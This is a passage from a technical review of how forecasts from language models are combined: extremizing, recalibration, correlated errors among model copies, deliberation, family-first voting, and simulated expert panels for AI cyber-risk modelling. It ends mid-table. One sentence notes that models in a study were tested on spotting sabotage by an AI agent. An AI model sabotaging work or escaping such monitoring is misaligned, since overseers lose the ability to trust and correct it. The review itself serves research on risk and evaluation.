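
Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 0.0042. This gain equals the variance of the runs around their mean, so a run typically differed from that mean by about 0.065. Averaging ten independent runs already removes nine-tenths of the sampling variance, so even an unlimited number of runs would have improved the score by only about another 0.0005.

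A model that only read and combined the ten forecasts did worse than their mean because it gave too much weight to outliers. With its searches, the supervisor beat the mean by 0.0015. Recalibration helped most, with a gain of either 0.0049 or 0.0064, both larger than the gain from averaging. The exact gain is unclear because Alur and colleagues give 0.1076 as the score of both the full system and the recalibrated mean.

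The system's lead over the superforecasters was not statistically significant. The test was also retrospective, and about 1.65% of the search results revealed something that happened after the forecast date. Replacing the forecast with 0.5 on every heavily affected question worsened an earlier version's score by less than 0.001, so these leaks probably don't explain much of the result. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106.

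### Platt scaling as extremizing

The final step uses Platt scaling, a standard way to recalibrate forecasts. It turns a probability *p* into a probability *q* with

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*

Researchers normally choose *a* and the offset *b* to fit past forecasts and outcomes. With *b* = 0, this is exactly the extremizing formula. Alur and colleagues prove that if *p* is the logarithmic pool, the result is the extremized logarithmic pool.

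Platt scaling can also extremize a forecast away from a base rate. This multiplies the forecast's log odds by *a* and adds an offset *b*, which is (1 − *a*) times the base rate's log odds. In the earlier example of rain in Phoenix, *a* is 2 and the base rate's log odds are −2.197, so *b* is +2.197. A negative offset could correct the lean toward "yes" that Schoenegger and colleagues found.

Platt scaling can correct several faults, including excessive caution, overconfidence and a bias towards "yes", so an improvement does not show which one a model had. When Metaculus recalibrated its tournament bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. The bots were clearly miscalibrated, but that figure alone doesn't show in what way.

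Alur and colleagues chose a factor above 1 because they found that models hedge toward 0.5. They suspect that training on human feedback causes this, and changing the prompt did little to prevent it. In one of their examples, o3 forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would keep a world record for another month, and lowered its answer from 0.98 to 0.97 to allow for unknown risks. In another, it put the chance that a bond index would rise at 0.62, then lowered it to 0.60.

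Factors of only 1.12 and 1.21 would reverse these two changes. The first change may not have been a mistake, since the month included the Paris Olympics. The improvement across 498 questions is much better evidence of excessive caution than either example.

Neyman and Roughgarden derived the factor √3 for large panels of experts whose evidence may overlap to an unknown degree, so the choice has little to do with hedging. Alur and colleagues adopted it to avoid fitting the factor to the benchmark, and it happened to improve the score. In hindsight the best factor for their system was 2.27, though it improved the score only modestly. Fitting the correction to a different set of forecasting questions gave a score of 0.1104, an improvement on the mean just over half as large as the one from √3. A correction can therefore depend on the questions as well as on the model.

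### The reason for extremizing that survives for copies

Averages of human forecasts need extremizing mainly because different people have different evidence. This reason doesn't apply to runs of one model that have read the same material. The remaining reason to extremize is that the forecasts from every run are hedged, and averaging cannot remove the hedging.

Suppose the right probability is 0.80, with log odds of 1.386, but a model's hedging halves its log odds. Its runs then scatter around 0.667, and averaging three or three hundred of them still gives about 0.667. Multiplying the log odds by 2 restores 0.80. But if the model does not hedge and 0.667 was right, the same correction moves the forecast to 0.80 and adds 0.018 to the expected Brier score. Because the forecasts are identical in the two cases, the organisation can determine which factor to use only from a record of outcomes.

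An organisation can also use such a record to distinguish hedging from scattered evidence, by fitting one correction factor to single runs and another to averages and comparing the two. If forecasters are calibrated but have different evidence, a single forecast needs no correction, while the average needs a larger factor as the panel grows. If the runs share all their evidence and their forecasts are hedged, one run and the average of ten need nearly the same factor, differing slightly because of sampling noise.

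The AIA Forecaster falls between these cases because its agents search separately and can find different articles. Its best factor of 2.27 may therefore correct for some scattered evidence as well as for hedging. The best factor for the superforecasters on the same benchmark was lower, at 1.72, even though they probably had more separate evidence than the ten runs. This difference fits the explanation that o3 hedges.

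Other models are overconfident and need a factor below 1. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites a 2025 test in which frontier models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Because the right factor differs between models, an organisation should fit it separately for each one.

Even for one model, multiplying log-odds by a single factor may not suit both common and rare events. Zhu and Griffiths applied the Bayesian sampler to language models. In the version that moves every answer a fifth of the way toward 0.5, an underlying probability of 0.20 becomes 0.26 and one of 0.02 becomes 0.116. Recovering the underlying probability takes a factor of 1.33 in the first case and 1.92 in the second. If an organisation fitted a factor of 1.33 to everyday news questions and applied it to the rare event, it would get about 0.06, three times the right probability.

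### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, runs five independent trials on each question. In each trial, a model takes up to ten steps. At each step, it chooses an action, such as a web search, and updates a short summary containing its current probability, its confidence, the evidence for and against, and open questions. The prompt includes the market price if one is available. Despite the system's name, the model states each new probability directly instead of calculating it with Bayes' rule.

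One question was whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The five trials gave forecasts with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.20. One trial gave 0.28 because its reasoning took into account that the site used fixed map images, which people would have to edit by hand. The site did not make the change in time. The mean forecast had a squared error of 0.32, compared with 0.08 for that trial. Extremizing the mean by √3 would have raised it to 0.62, further from the actual outcome.

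The system was designed to combine trials hierarchically. The method treats their log odds as noisy measurements of one underlying value, and assumes that this value lies near a prior estimate such as a market price or base rate. Let *m* be the mean log odds of *K* trials and σ² their variance. Let *b* be the prior's log odds, and τ² the variance of underlying values around their priors. The combined log odds are

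α*m* + (1 − α)*b*, where α = *K*τ²/(*K*τ² + σ²)

Since α is never above 1, this moves the average toward the prior, most of all when the trials disagree. Extremizing instead moves the average away from a base rate. For event A in the example panel, the logarithmic pool is 0.186 and σ² is 0.46. With a base rate of 0.05 and τ² = 1, α is 0.87 and the estimate falls to 0.16. Extremizing the pool away from the same base rate by a factor of 1.42 raised it to 0.30. The hierarchical method models disagreement as noise, while extremizing assumes that the evaluators have separate evidence.

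Differences between repeated runs are usually better interpreted as noise, but Murphy found no benefit from moving the average toward the prior. Tuning a simplified version of the method on 400 ForecastBench questions gave α = 1, which is the ordinary logarithmic pool.

Accuracy rose with the number of trials, and averaging log odds was slightly more accurate than averaging probabilities. Averaging can help more when the trials vary more. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on market questions, the mean standard deviation between trials was 0.094 without the running summary and 0.030 with it. Squaring these figures suggests that averaging can improve the Brier score by roughly 0.009 without the summary but only 0.001 with it. The summary also made the averaged forecasts more accurate.

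Recalibration used Platt scaling with a separate offset for each source of questions, because a model can be too confident about one kind of question and too cautious about another. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, an earlier version of the paper, credited both aggregation and recalibration in its abstract with improving the system. The newer version reports no statistically clear gain from recalibration for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, recalibration raised the ForecastBench index by 0.7 to 1.8 points, and helped more when the prompt left out the crowd's forecast. Near an index of 70, one point corresponds to about 0.006 on the Brier score, so these gains are similar in size to the AIA Forecaster's.

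Murphy also tried a supervisor modelled on the AIA Forecaster's, but it did worse than the mean in preliminary tests. The two results may differ because the AIA Forecaster's supervisor overrides the mean only when its confidence is high.

The complete system scored 73.3 on the 400 questions, compared with 69.9 for a baseline that used market prices and base rates but no language model. Most of the clear improvement was on data series. On market questions, the system scored 83.8 and the baseline 81.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

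### Combining evidence instead of forecasts

Someone who pools only final probabilities cannot tell whether two runs relied on the same report. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking a model about each piece of evidence separately and calculating the final forecast with a formula.

The method starts with a prior, taken from historical data where possible and otherwise from the model's background knowledge. The model then sees the question with one piece of evidence at a time and labels how strongly that evidence supports each possible answer, without forecasting the outcome. A fixed procedure converts the labels into likelihoods, the probabilities of seeing the evidence if each answer is true. The model also identifies where the evidence came from, and the method keeps only one item from each group with a common source. Bayes' rule then combines the remaining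 likelihoods with the prior.

The grouping can change the organisation's decision. Suppose the base rate for an incident is 0.05, and two news articles report the same audit finding, which is three times as likely if an incident is coming as if one isn't. Counting both articles multiplies the odds by 9 and gives a probability of 0.32, so the organisation buys its $250,000 safeguard. Counting the audit once gives 0.14, and the organisation doesn't buy it. The user can also remove any item and recalculate the forecast to see how much that item contributed.

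Chen and colleagues found that their method beat a single prompt containing the same evidence on most measures of accuracy and calibration. Murphy had less success with a similar idea. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of search results would be if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no", and Murphy combined the ratios of the ratings using Bayes' rule. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7 on the Brier index, compared with 63.1 for the starting estimates and 70.4 for the probabilities that the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster stated after reading the same evidence.

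Part of the difficulty was overlapping evidence. Murphy allowed for it by raising every likelihood ratio to a power below 1. A power of 0.5, for example, makes two copies of one report count as one. The best version used 0.35, and one other version did best with a power of 0, which ignores the evidence. Using the same power throughout also weakens evidence that is not duplicated, whereas grouping by source removes only the copies. The two studies also used different baselines. LEAP's was a single reading of all the evidence, while Murphy's was a model that had updated its forecast step by step.

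Grouping sources does not make the interpretations independent, because the same model interprets every item. LEAP can query the model about an item several times and reduce the item's weight if the answers vary. But if the model misinterprets the audit in the same way each time, the answers will agree and LEAP will not reduce the audit's weight.

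## Correlated errors among copies and relatives of one model, 2025 to 2026

A panel's value depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on the set's precision tend to be "remarkably low".

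### The limit on a panel's worth

Suppose *n* evaluators answer a long list of questions. Each evaluator's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two evaluators have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ² each, divided by *n*²:

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

An average of *m* independent evaluators has variance σ²/*m*. The two variances are equal when

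*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This *m* is the effective number of evaluators. It equals *n* when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. As *n* grows, it approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is worth less than two independent evaluators.

Suppose a model's shared error has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, and each run adds sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The typical error of one run is √(0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.180. Averaging ten runs divides only the noise variance by ten, so the typical error falls to 0.153, and no number of runs brings it below 0.150. The correlation between the errors of two runs is the shared fraction of the variance, 0.0225/0.0325 = 0.69. Averaging ten runs therefore reduces error only as much as averaging 1.38 runs with independent errors would, and a million runs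 are equivalent to 1.44. A single run of a model with half the shared error and the same noise would have a typical error of 0.125, which is lower than the first model can reach with any number of runs.

When ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, their average appears accurate to within about 0.10/√10 = 0.032, but its typical error is almost five times as large.

A panel with a higher effective number can be less accurate. If a careless prompt tripled the sampling noise to 0.30, the correlation would drop to 0.20 and ten runs would be equivalent to 3.6 independent ones instead of 1.4. But the typical error of their average would rise to 0.177, because each run would be much less accurate. The effective number also does not reflect any error that is the same on every question, such as a constant lean toward "yes", because adding a constant does not change a correlation.

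*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for the variance of yes-or-no votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves a related limit on the accuracy of such votes. In its model, an evaluator errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and all evaluators share part of that score. If every evaluator is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, an infinite panel still gets 11.7% of questions wrong, even with the best rule for combining votes. If the errors were independent, that rate would fall to zero.

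### What pooling, projection and extremizing do to shared error

Pooling keeps all of a shared error, whether it averages probabilities or log odds.

Projection removes only the part of the error that breaks a rule of probability. Suppose the correct probabilities for A and not-A are 0.40 and 0.60, and every run returns the example panel's averages, 0.20 and 0.70. Projection changes these to 0.25 and 0.75, which reduces the total squared error from 0.050 to 0.045. Nine-tenths of the squared error remains because the new errors, −0.15 and +0.15, cancel when added, so the two probabilities already sum to 1.

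A model's probability for not-A, subtracted from 1, works like a second evaluator's estimate of A. If both estimates have a shared error of 0.15, and the errors have correlation *c*, averaging the estimates leaves an error of 0.15 × √((1 + *c*)/2). That is 0.106 when *c* is 0, but 0.146 when *c* is 0.9. Asking a model related questions therefore reduces its shared error only if it makes different mistakes on them.

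Extremizing multiplies a shared error in log odds by the extremizing factor. Suppose the right probability is 0.40 and every run's log odds are too low by 0.5, which makes the forecast 0.29. A factor of √3 raises the shared error from 0.50 to 0.87. It also moves the correct part of the forecast further from even odds, so the forecast falls to 0.17. If the shared error is hedging toward 0.5, however, the right factor can undo it.

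### How strongly models' errors are correlated

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both missed a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on a test with up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

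Pairs of models shared more mistakes if they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. In the group of 71, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 13 points. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the link with accuracy, because accurate models will agree on answers that the key wrongly counts as errors.

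*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* measured how strongly errors correlate among copies of the same model. Fifteen open-weight models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people know. Errors are on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. Across questions, the errors of a model's runs had a correlation of 0.906 because every run shared the model's average error on each question. After subtracting that average, the runs were nearly independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Combining thirty copies reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single run. If the copies had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

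All fifteen models shared a pattern of error, overestimating quantities below about two million and underestimating larger ones. But this pattern explained a median of only 17% of the variance in the question-by-question errors. A linear correction fitted to questions with known answers removed the models' overall bias but not the question-by-question errors. Past outcomes can therefore be used to correct a shared error only to the extent that the error follows a rule that also holds for new questions.

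For forecasts, the main measurement comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes".

The same study examined whether human forecasters had adopted these errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the human crowd's forecasts moved in the models' direction afterwards, with a correlation of 0.20. But they also moved toward the eventual outcomes, and once the analysis allowed for that, the estimated effect of the models was 0.023, with a standard error of 0.025. The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result doesn't rule out that people were copying the models.

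Other studies use models as judges, which label a text or choose the better of two answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences were logically related. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and the corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79.

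*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges built from five much smaller open-weight models were less accurate, and their errors were less correlated.

| Study | Panel | Correlation | Effective number | Limit for any size |
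|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 runs of one model | 0.906 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 runs, each from a different model | 0.591 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models | 0.771 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.79 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges from 5 small models | 0.206 | 3.51 | 4.85 |

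The rows come from different tasks, so the panels can't be ranked against each other. Within the judging study, the most accurate models shared the most errors. Hossain and colleagues tested whether this was because strong models fail only on hard questions, where all models fail. After they adjusted for how difficult the weaker judges had found each pair, the average correlation between frontier models rose only from 0.465 to 0.467.

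Treating correlated votes as independent can also make a result look more certain than it is. On one type of question, Hossain and colleagues drew repeated panels of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges preferred the better answers more often than chance would predict. In 28% of the panels, the result was statistically significant only when every vote counted as a separate observation.

### Why perfect forecasters have correlated errors

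The figure of 0.77 for forecasts is flawed because *The Oracle's Fingerprint* defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If two forecasters each give a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads, both have an error of −0.5 when it lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake.

The error has two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − true chance) + (true chance − outcome)

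A forecaster's measured error combines its own mistake with outcome noise, which is the same for every forecaster. Suppose every event has a true chance of 0.20, and two forecasters make independent mistakes with a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance of each forecaster's mistakes is 0.0225 and the variance of the outcome noise is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, so their measured errors have a correlation of 0.16/0.1825 = 0.88, which is higher than the correlation between the three models.

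Scores from the same study help separate outcome noise from the models' own shared error. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084. Outcome noise was probably no higher than about that, because even a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score equals the outcome noise. The three models' errors had an average variance of about 0.163 and a correlation of 0.77, so a pair of models shared about 0.125 of that variance. Subtracting 0.084 from both the shared and the total variance leaves 0.041 and 0.079, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, the three models would be worth about 1.5 independent forecasters instead of 1.18.

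This rough calculation assumes that the models' errors were unrelated to whatever the crowd could not foresee. It also counts errors the models made because they lacked news that the crowd had, since they saw only the question and its background. The shared error is still large after the correction, but it is unclear how it compares with that of human forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. A fair comparison would use people's errors on the same yes-or-no questions, because those errors contain the same outcome noise.

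The objection does not apply to the multiple-choice tests, the Fermi problems or the judging tasks, because their correct answers are fixed. However, the recorded answers may be wrong or debatable. An audit of the Fermi problems flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' common error by only about 5%. In Kohli's data, a judge can be counted as wrong for agreeing with 45 of the 100 people. Kohli therefore shuffled each judge's errors among sentence pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. The correlation would have survived the shuffling if shared difficulty had caused it, but it fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

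Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared 32 models with the full spread of human labels on the same three datasets. Scored against a single correct label, the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes. Matching the spread of human opinion as closely as the 32 models did would take 2.30 to 3.75 randomly chosen people. The second measure is closer to what an organisation needs from a panel that estimates probabilities, but even by that measure most of the 32 models add almost nothing.

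None of the tasks with fixed answers involves forecasting, so the correlation between models' errors about future events is less certain than the table's precise figures suggest.

### Mixing different models

Adding a weaker model to a panel helps only if its errors differ enough from the other models' errors. Suppose one model has a typical error of 0.15 and another has 0.20. Their equal-weight average is more accurate than the better model alone only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.46. With optimal weights, the limit rises to 0.75, the ratio of the two typical errors. Above that, the weaker model should get no weight. Many of the correlations in the table are too high for an equal-weight average to improve on the better model.

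The same arithmetic explains why a mix of models can beat a typical member of the panel without beating the best. In the Fermi study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture improved on the most accurate model. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026), the majority vote of three models beat the best one in only 10% of 4,060 trios. Nobody knows in advance which model is best, however. When the study picked the best model on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, the vote beat it in 19% of trios.

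The same study warns against choosing models by a diversity score. One such score, the share of questions that two models do not both answer correctly, was almost perfectly correlated with low average accuracy, so an organisation that maximised it would mostly choose inaccurate ones. Turkmen and colleagues prove that choosing the most accurate models gives the best panel if the models' errors are independent, but not necessarily if the errors are correlated.

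The forecasting company Mantic looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of forecasts among models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) scores 101 possible teams of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. The forecasts came from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b that Mantic had trained to forecast. The best team had two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

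The researchers conclude that the best team never relies on one model, but their design guaranteed this by allowing at most three forecasts per model, which ruled out all 25 teams with four or five forecasts from the same model. A second test, which varied the models' weights continuously, did include single models. On a scale where a constant forecast of 0.5 earns 0 points and a perfect forecaster earns 100, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the trained model gained about 2.7. These gains have no confidence intervals, and the researchers chose the weights on the same questions they used to measure the gains.

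The most informative result is that leaving out Grok 4, which was only third in accuracy, worsened the best team's score by 1.7 points. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini worsened it by less than 0.1. Grok's forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. The researchers measured this by comparing the forecasts with one another, so outcome noise did not affect the measurement.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* combined pairs of weaker models on ForecastBench, with weights learned from separate questions. In 11 of 16 groups of forecasters, at least one pair matched or beat the group's strongest model. There were about 70 pairs per group, so some of these results may be luck. Combining more than two models did not consistently help.

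When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier judges, the effective number of judges rose from 1.88 to 3.83, but the majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own.

### Letting the evaluators confer

Human forecasters often improve when they discuss their reasons. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether language models do too, using 202 resolved Metaculus questions. In groups of three, the models forecast separately, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised their forecasts. The mixed group contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each of the other groups contained three copies of one of these models. The table gives the logarithmic score of each group's median forecast, where lower is better.

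| Group | Background information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Same for all three | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Mixed | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies | Same for all three | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.017), which is modest evidence given four comparisons. The background information did not make the initial forecasts more accurate, so the experiment could not show whether copies benefit from pooling useful facts.

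A later experiment found the same contrast between mixed groups and groups of copies. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discuss each task until they agreed. The tasks were to count disks in a jar, judge research papers, spot sabotage by an AI agent and forecast football matches. On all four, the mixed groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the averages of their first answers. The researchers tested groups of copies on the first two tasks and found no benefit from discussion.

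But the best single model beat the mixed groups on three of the four tasks. Google's model was best on the jar and the football but the worst of the three at spotting sabotage, and Anthropic's was best on the papers. Discussion in a mixed group is therefore most useful when an organisation doesn't know which model suits its questions.

Discussion among copies can also hide their shared errors. In the Fermi study, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of a team's answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. The closer agreement was therefore little reason to trust the answers more.

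### Pooling by family first

Sometimes a panel contains many copies of one model and a few other evaluators. Suppose eight runs of one model give an event a probability of 0.80, and two other models each give it 0.30. The flat average is 0.70. Averaging the eight runs first, then averaging the three models, gives 0.47. An organisation considering a $600,000 safeguard against a $1 million loss would buy it at 0.70 but not at 0.47.

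The Fermi study found a correlation of 0.906 between runs of one model and 0.591 between models. If the three models have these correlations and are equally accurate, the weights that minimise the expected squared error give the eight runs 38% of the total weight. The pooled probability is then 0.49, close to the second figure.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 models from eight families that answered questions about images. Errors had an average correlation of 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families. Five of the models belonged to one family, and together they could outvote better answers. On 2.5% of the questions in one benchmark, the best model was right but the ordinary weighted vote was wrong. Voting within families first, and then between them, got 26% of these questions right.

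The method also got some questions wrong that the ordinary vote had answered correctly. On the 48% of questions where both the best model and the majority were right but some models were wrong, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 90.2%. Because there were so many of these questions, the losses slightly outweighed the gains.

Bugaud identifies three conditions for family-first voting to win. Errors must be more correlated within families than between them, every family must be right more than half the time, and the families must differ in size. If all families are the same size, flat and family-first averages of probabilities are identical. Giving weak families equal weight lowers accuracy. The method can also lose when the largest family is the one with the necessary skill. On a benchmark that required reading text in images, the five related models included the best readers, and a version of family-first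 voting that favoured stronger families still lost 0.6 percentage points.

A compromise is to reduce the weight of large families without making all families equal. Bugaud divided each model's weight by the size of its family raised to the power 0.4, and also gave more weight to families with a strong member. This improved on the ordinary vote by 0.17 to 0.31 percentage points on three benchmarks. The adjustment for size alone gives 0.62 for the panel of eight runs and two other models.

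What should count as a family is less clear. Runs of one model clearly belong together, but the evidence about different models from one company is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that such models shared somewhat more errors than models from different companies did, while the Fermi study found no clear difference. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between Google's frontier models and 0.42 between frontier models from different companies. If the eight estimates of 0.80 came from eight equally accurate models, and their errors were no more correlated with one another than with those of the other two, the flat average of 0.70 would be the better forecast.

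## Simulated experts and mixed panels of people and models, 2025 to 2026

AI risk assessors often use one language model to simulate a whole panel of experts, because human experts are scarce and slow, and a risk model needs more estimates than most people have time to give. The simulated experts share errors because they are copies of the same model, and nobody can check most of their answers against outcomes.

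*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* divides a cyberattack into steps that must all succeed, such as gaining access to a network and encrypting its files. The probability of a successful attack is therefore

P(step 1) × P(step 2 if step 1 succeeds) × P(step 3 if step 2 succeeds) × …

Each probability also depends on the ability of the attackers' AI, which the experts judge from the hardest task it can complete on a test of hacking skills. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten risk factors, including the probabilities, the number of attackers and the damage per attack. With five levels of AI ability, each expert has to make 50 estimates and then revise them after a discussion. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates that the work for one risk model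 takes up to a month part-time, and the project had nine risk models.

### One model as five experts

The method of December 2025 gives this work to a language model:

1. The model analyses a hacking task and works out how an AI that could do it would help real attackers.
2. Playing one of five experts, it sets out the lowest and highest plausible values for a risk factor and makes an estimate.
3. It looks for signs that the estimate is over- or underconfident, and considers whether its practical implications are realistic.
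4. It gives a final estimate with a short rationale.
5. The researchers take the mean of the five experts' estimates.

One of the experts is a "red team operator", who simulates attacks on large companies and cares mainly about what works in practice. The researchers wrote detailed profiles like this one, with an AI model's help, to make the answers vary more. They also tried a second round in which the simulated experts reconsidered their estimates, but dropped it because it made little difference to the quality of the estimates.

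To calculate the total risk, the researchers simulate the risk model many times. Each time, they draw one expert at random and use that expert's numbers for every factor. This amounts to a linear pool of the experts' totals. Pooling each factor first could give a different total, because the average of products can differ from the product of averages.

### The comparison on ransomware

On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its factors, two quantities that are each 70% lower make the total 91% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much.

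It is unclear which panel was closer to the truth. The simulated experts' rationales treated success at hacking puzzles as weaker evidence of real-world danger, which is reasonable. The human experts also made obvious mistakes. One gave a value that was a third of the starting figure for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did. The researchers suspect that the five profiles were too similar to produce different opinions. A profile changes the role the model plays, but the model has the same training in every role. If the errors of any two of the five experts have a correlation of 0.9, the panel is equivalent to only about 1.09 independent experts.

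*Scalable Delphi* measured how much the profiles matter by giving the same ones to different models. On the ransomware questions, estimates from two profiles on one model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from one profile on two models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts had read a summary of one another's arguments, the difference between profiles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. An organisation that judged its uncertainty by the final spread within a one-model panel would therefore miss the much larger effect of switching models.

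Understating uncertainty can also bias the risk estimate itself. For quantities such as damage, the researchers fit a curve with a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the minimum, *m* is the most likely value and *b* is the maximum. If damage is most likely to be $1 million but could range from zero to $11 million, the mean is $2.5 million. If an expert keeps the most likely value but reduces the maximum to $2 million, the mean falls to $1 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those they started from, which partly explains why two of the nine risk models implied that current AI reduces the expected harm from attacks.

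### Repairing estimates that should rise

The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks the AI could do. The simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell as difficulty increased, although their instructions stated that an AI able to do a harder task could do all the easier ones.

A monotone repair removes such drops by replacing the estimates with the closest set, by squared distance, that never decreases. Suppose a panel estimates that an attack has a 0.30 probability of success with an AI that can do an easy task, 0.40 with one that can do a medium task and 0.35 with one that can do a hard task. The repair replaces the last two estimates with their average, giving 0.30, 0.375 and 0.375. If an average is lower than the estimate before it, the repair includes that estimate in the average too. For example, 0.39, 0.40 and 0.35 all become 0.38.

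De Finetti's geometric argument applies here as well. If the true probabilities never fall as AI ability rises, the repair cannot increase the total squared error. For example, if they are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, the repair reduces the total squared error of the first set of estimates from 0.083 to 0.076. But a monotone repair only moves probability between levels of AI ability, so the average estimate stays at 0.35. The average true probability is 0.50, so the panel still underestimates the risk by an average of 0.15.

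The repair also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the three estimates must rise. They describe different hypothetical AI systems, so the rules of probability don't require a rise. The estimates must rise only if greater ability never hinders an attacker and the ranking of tasks by difficulty is correct. The researchers suggest that the language model's estimates may reflect difficulty better than their ranking does. If so, the drop contained real information that the repair would erase.

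### Scalable Delphi

The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, is a standard way to consult experts. The experts answer separately, a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of their estimates and reasons, and they revise their answers. A typical study takes three to four months. *Scalable Delphi*, from February 2026, uses language models as both the experts and the facilitator.

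Because the true risks are unknown, the study's main test of accuracy uses a related task with known answers. Researchers had measured how often various AI agents succeed on three sets of hacking tasks. In each trial, one success rate was hidden, and a panel of five simulated experts estimated it from the others. The table gives correlations with the true rates and average errors in percentage points.

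| Hacking test | GPT-5.1 correlation | GPT-5.1 error | Claude Opus 4.1 correlation | Claude Opus 4.1 error | Error of guessing the average agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 5.7 | 0.95 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
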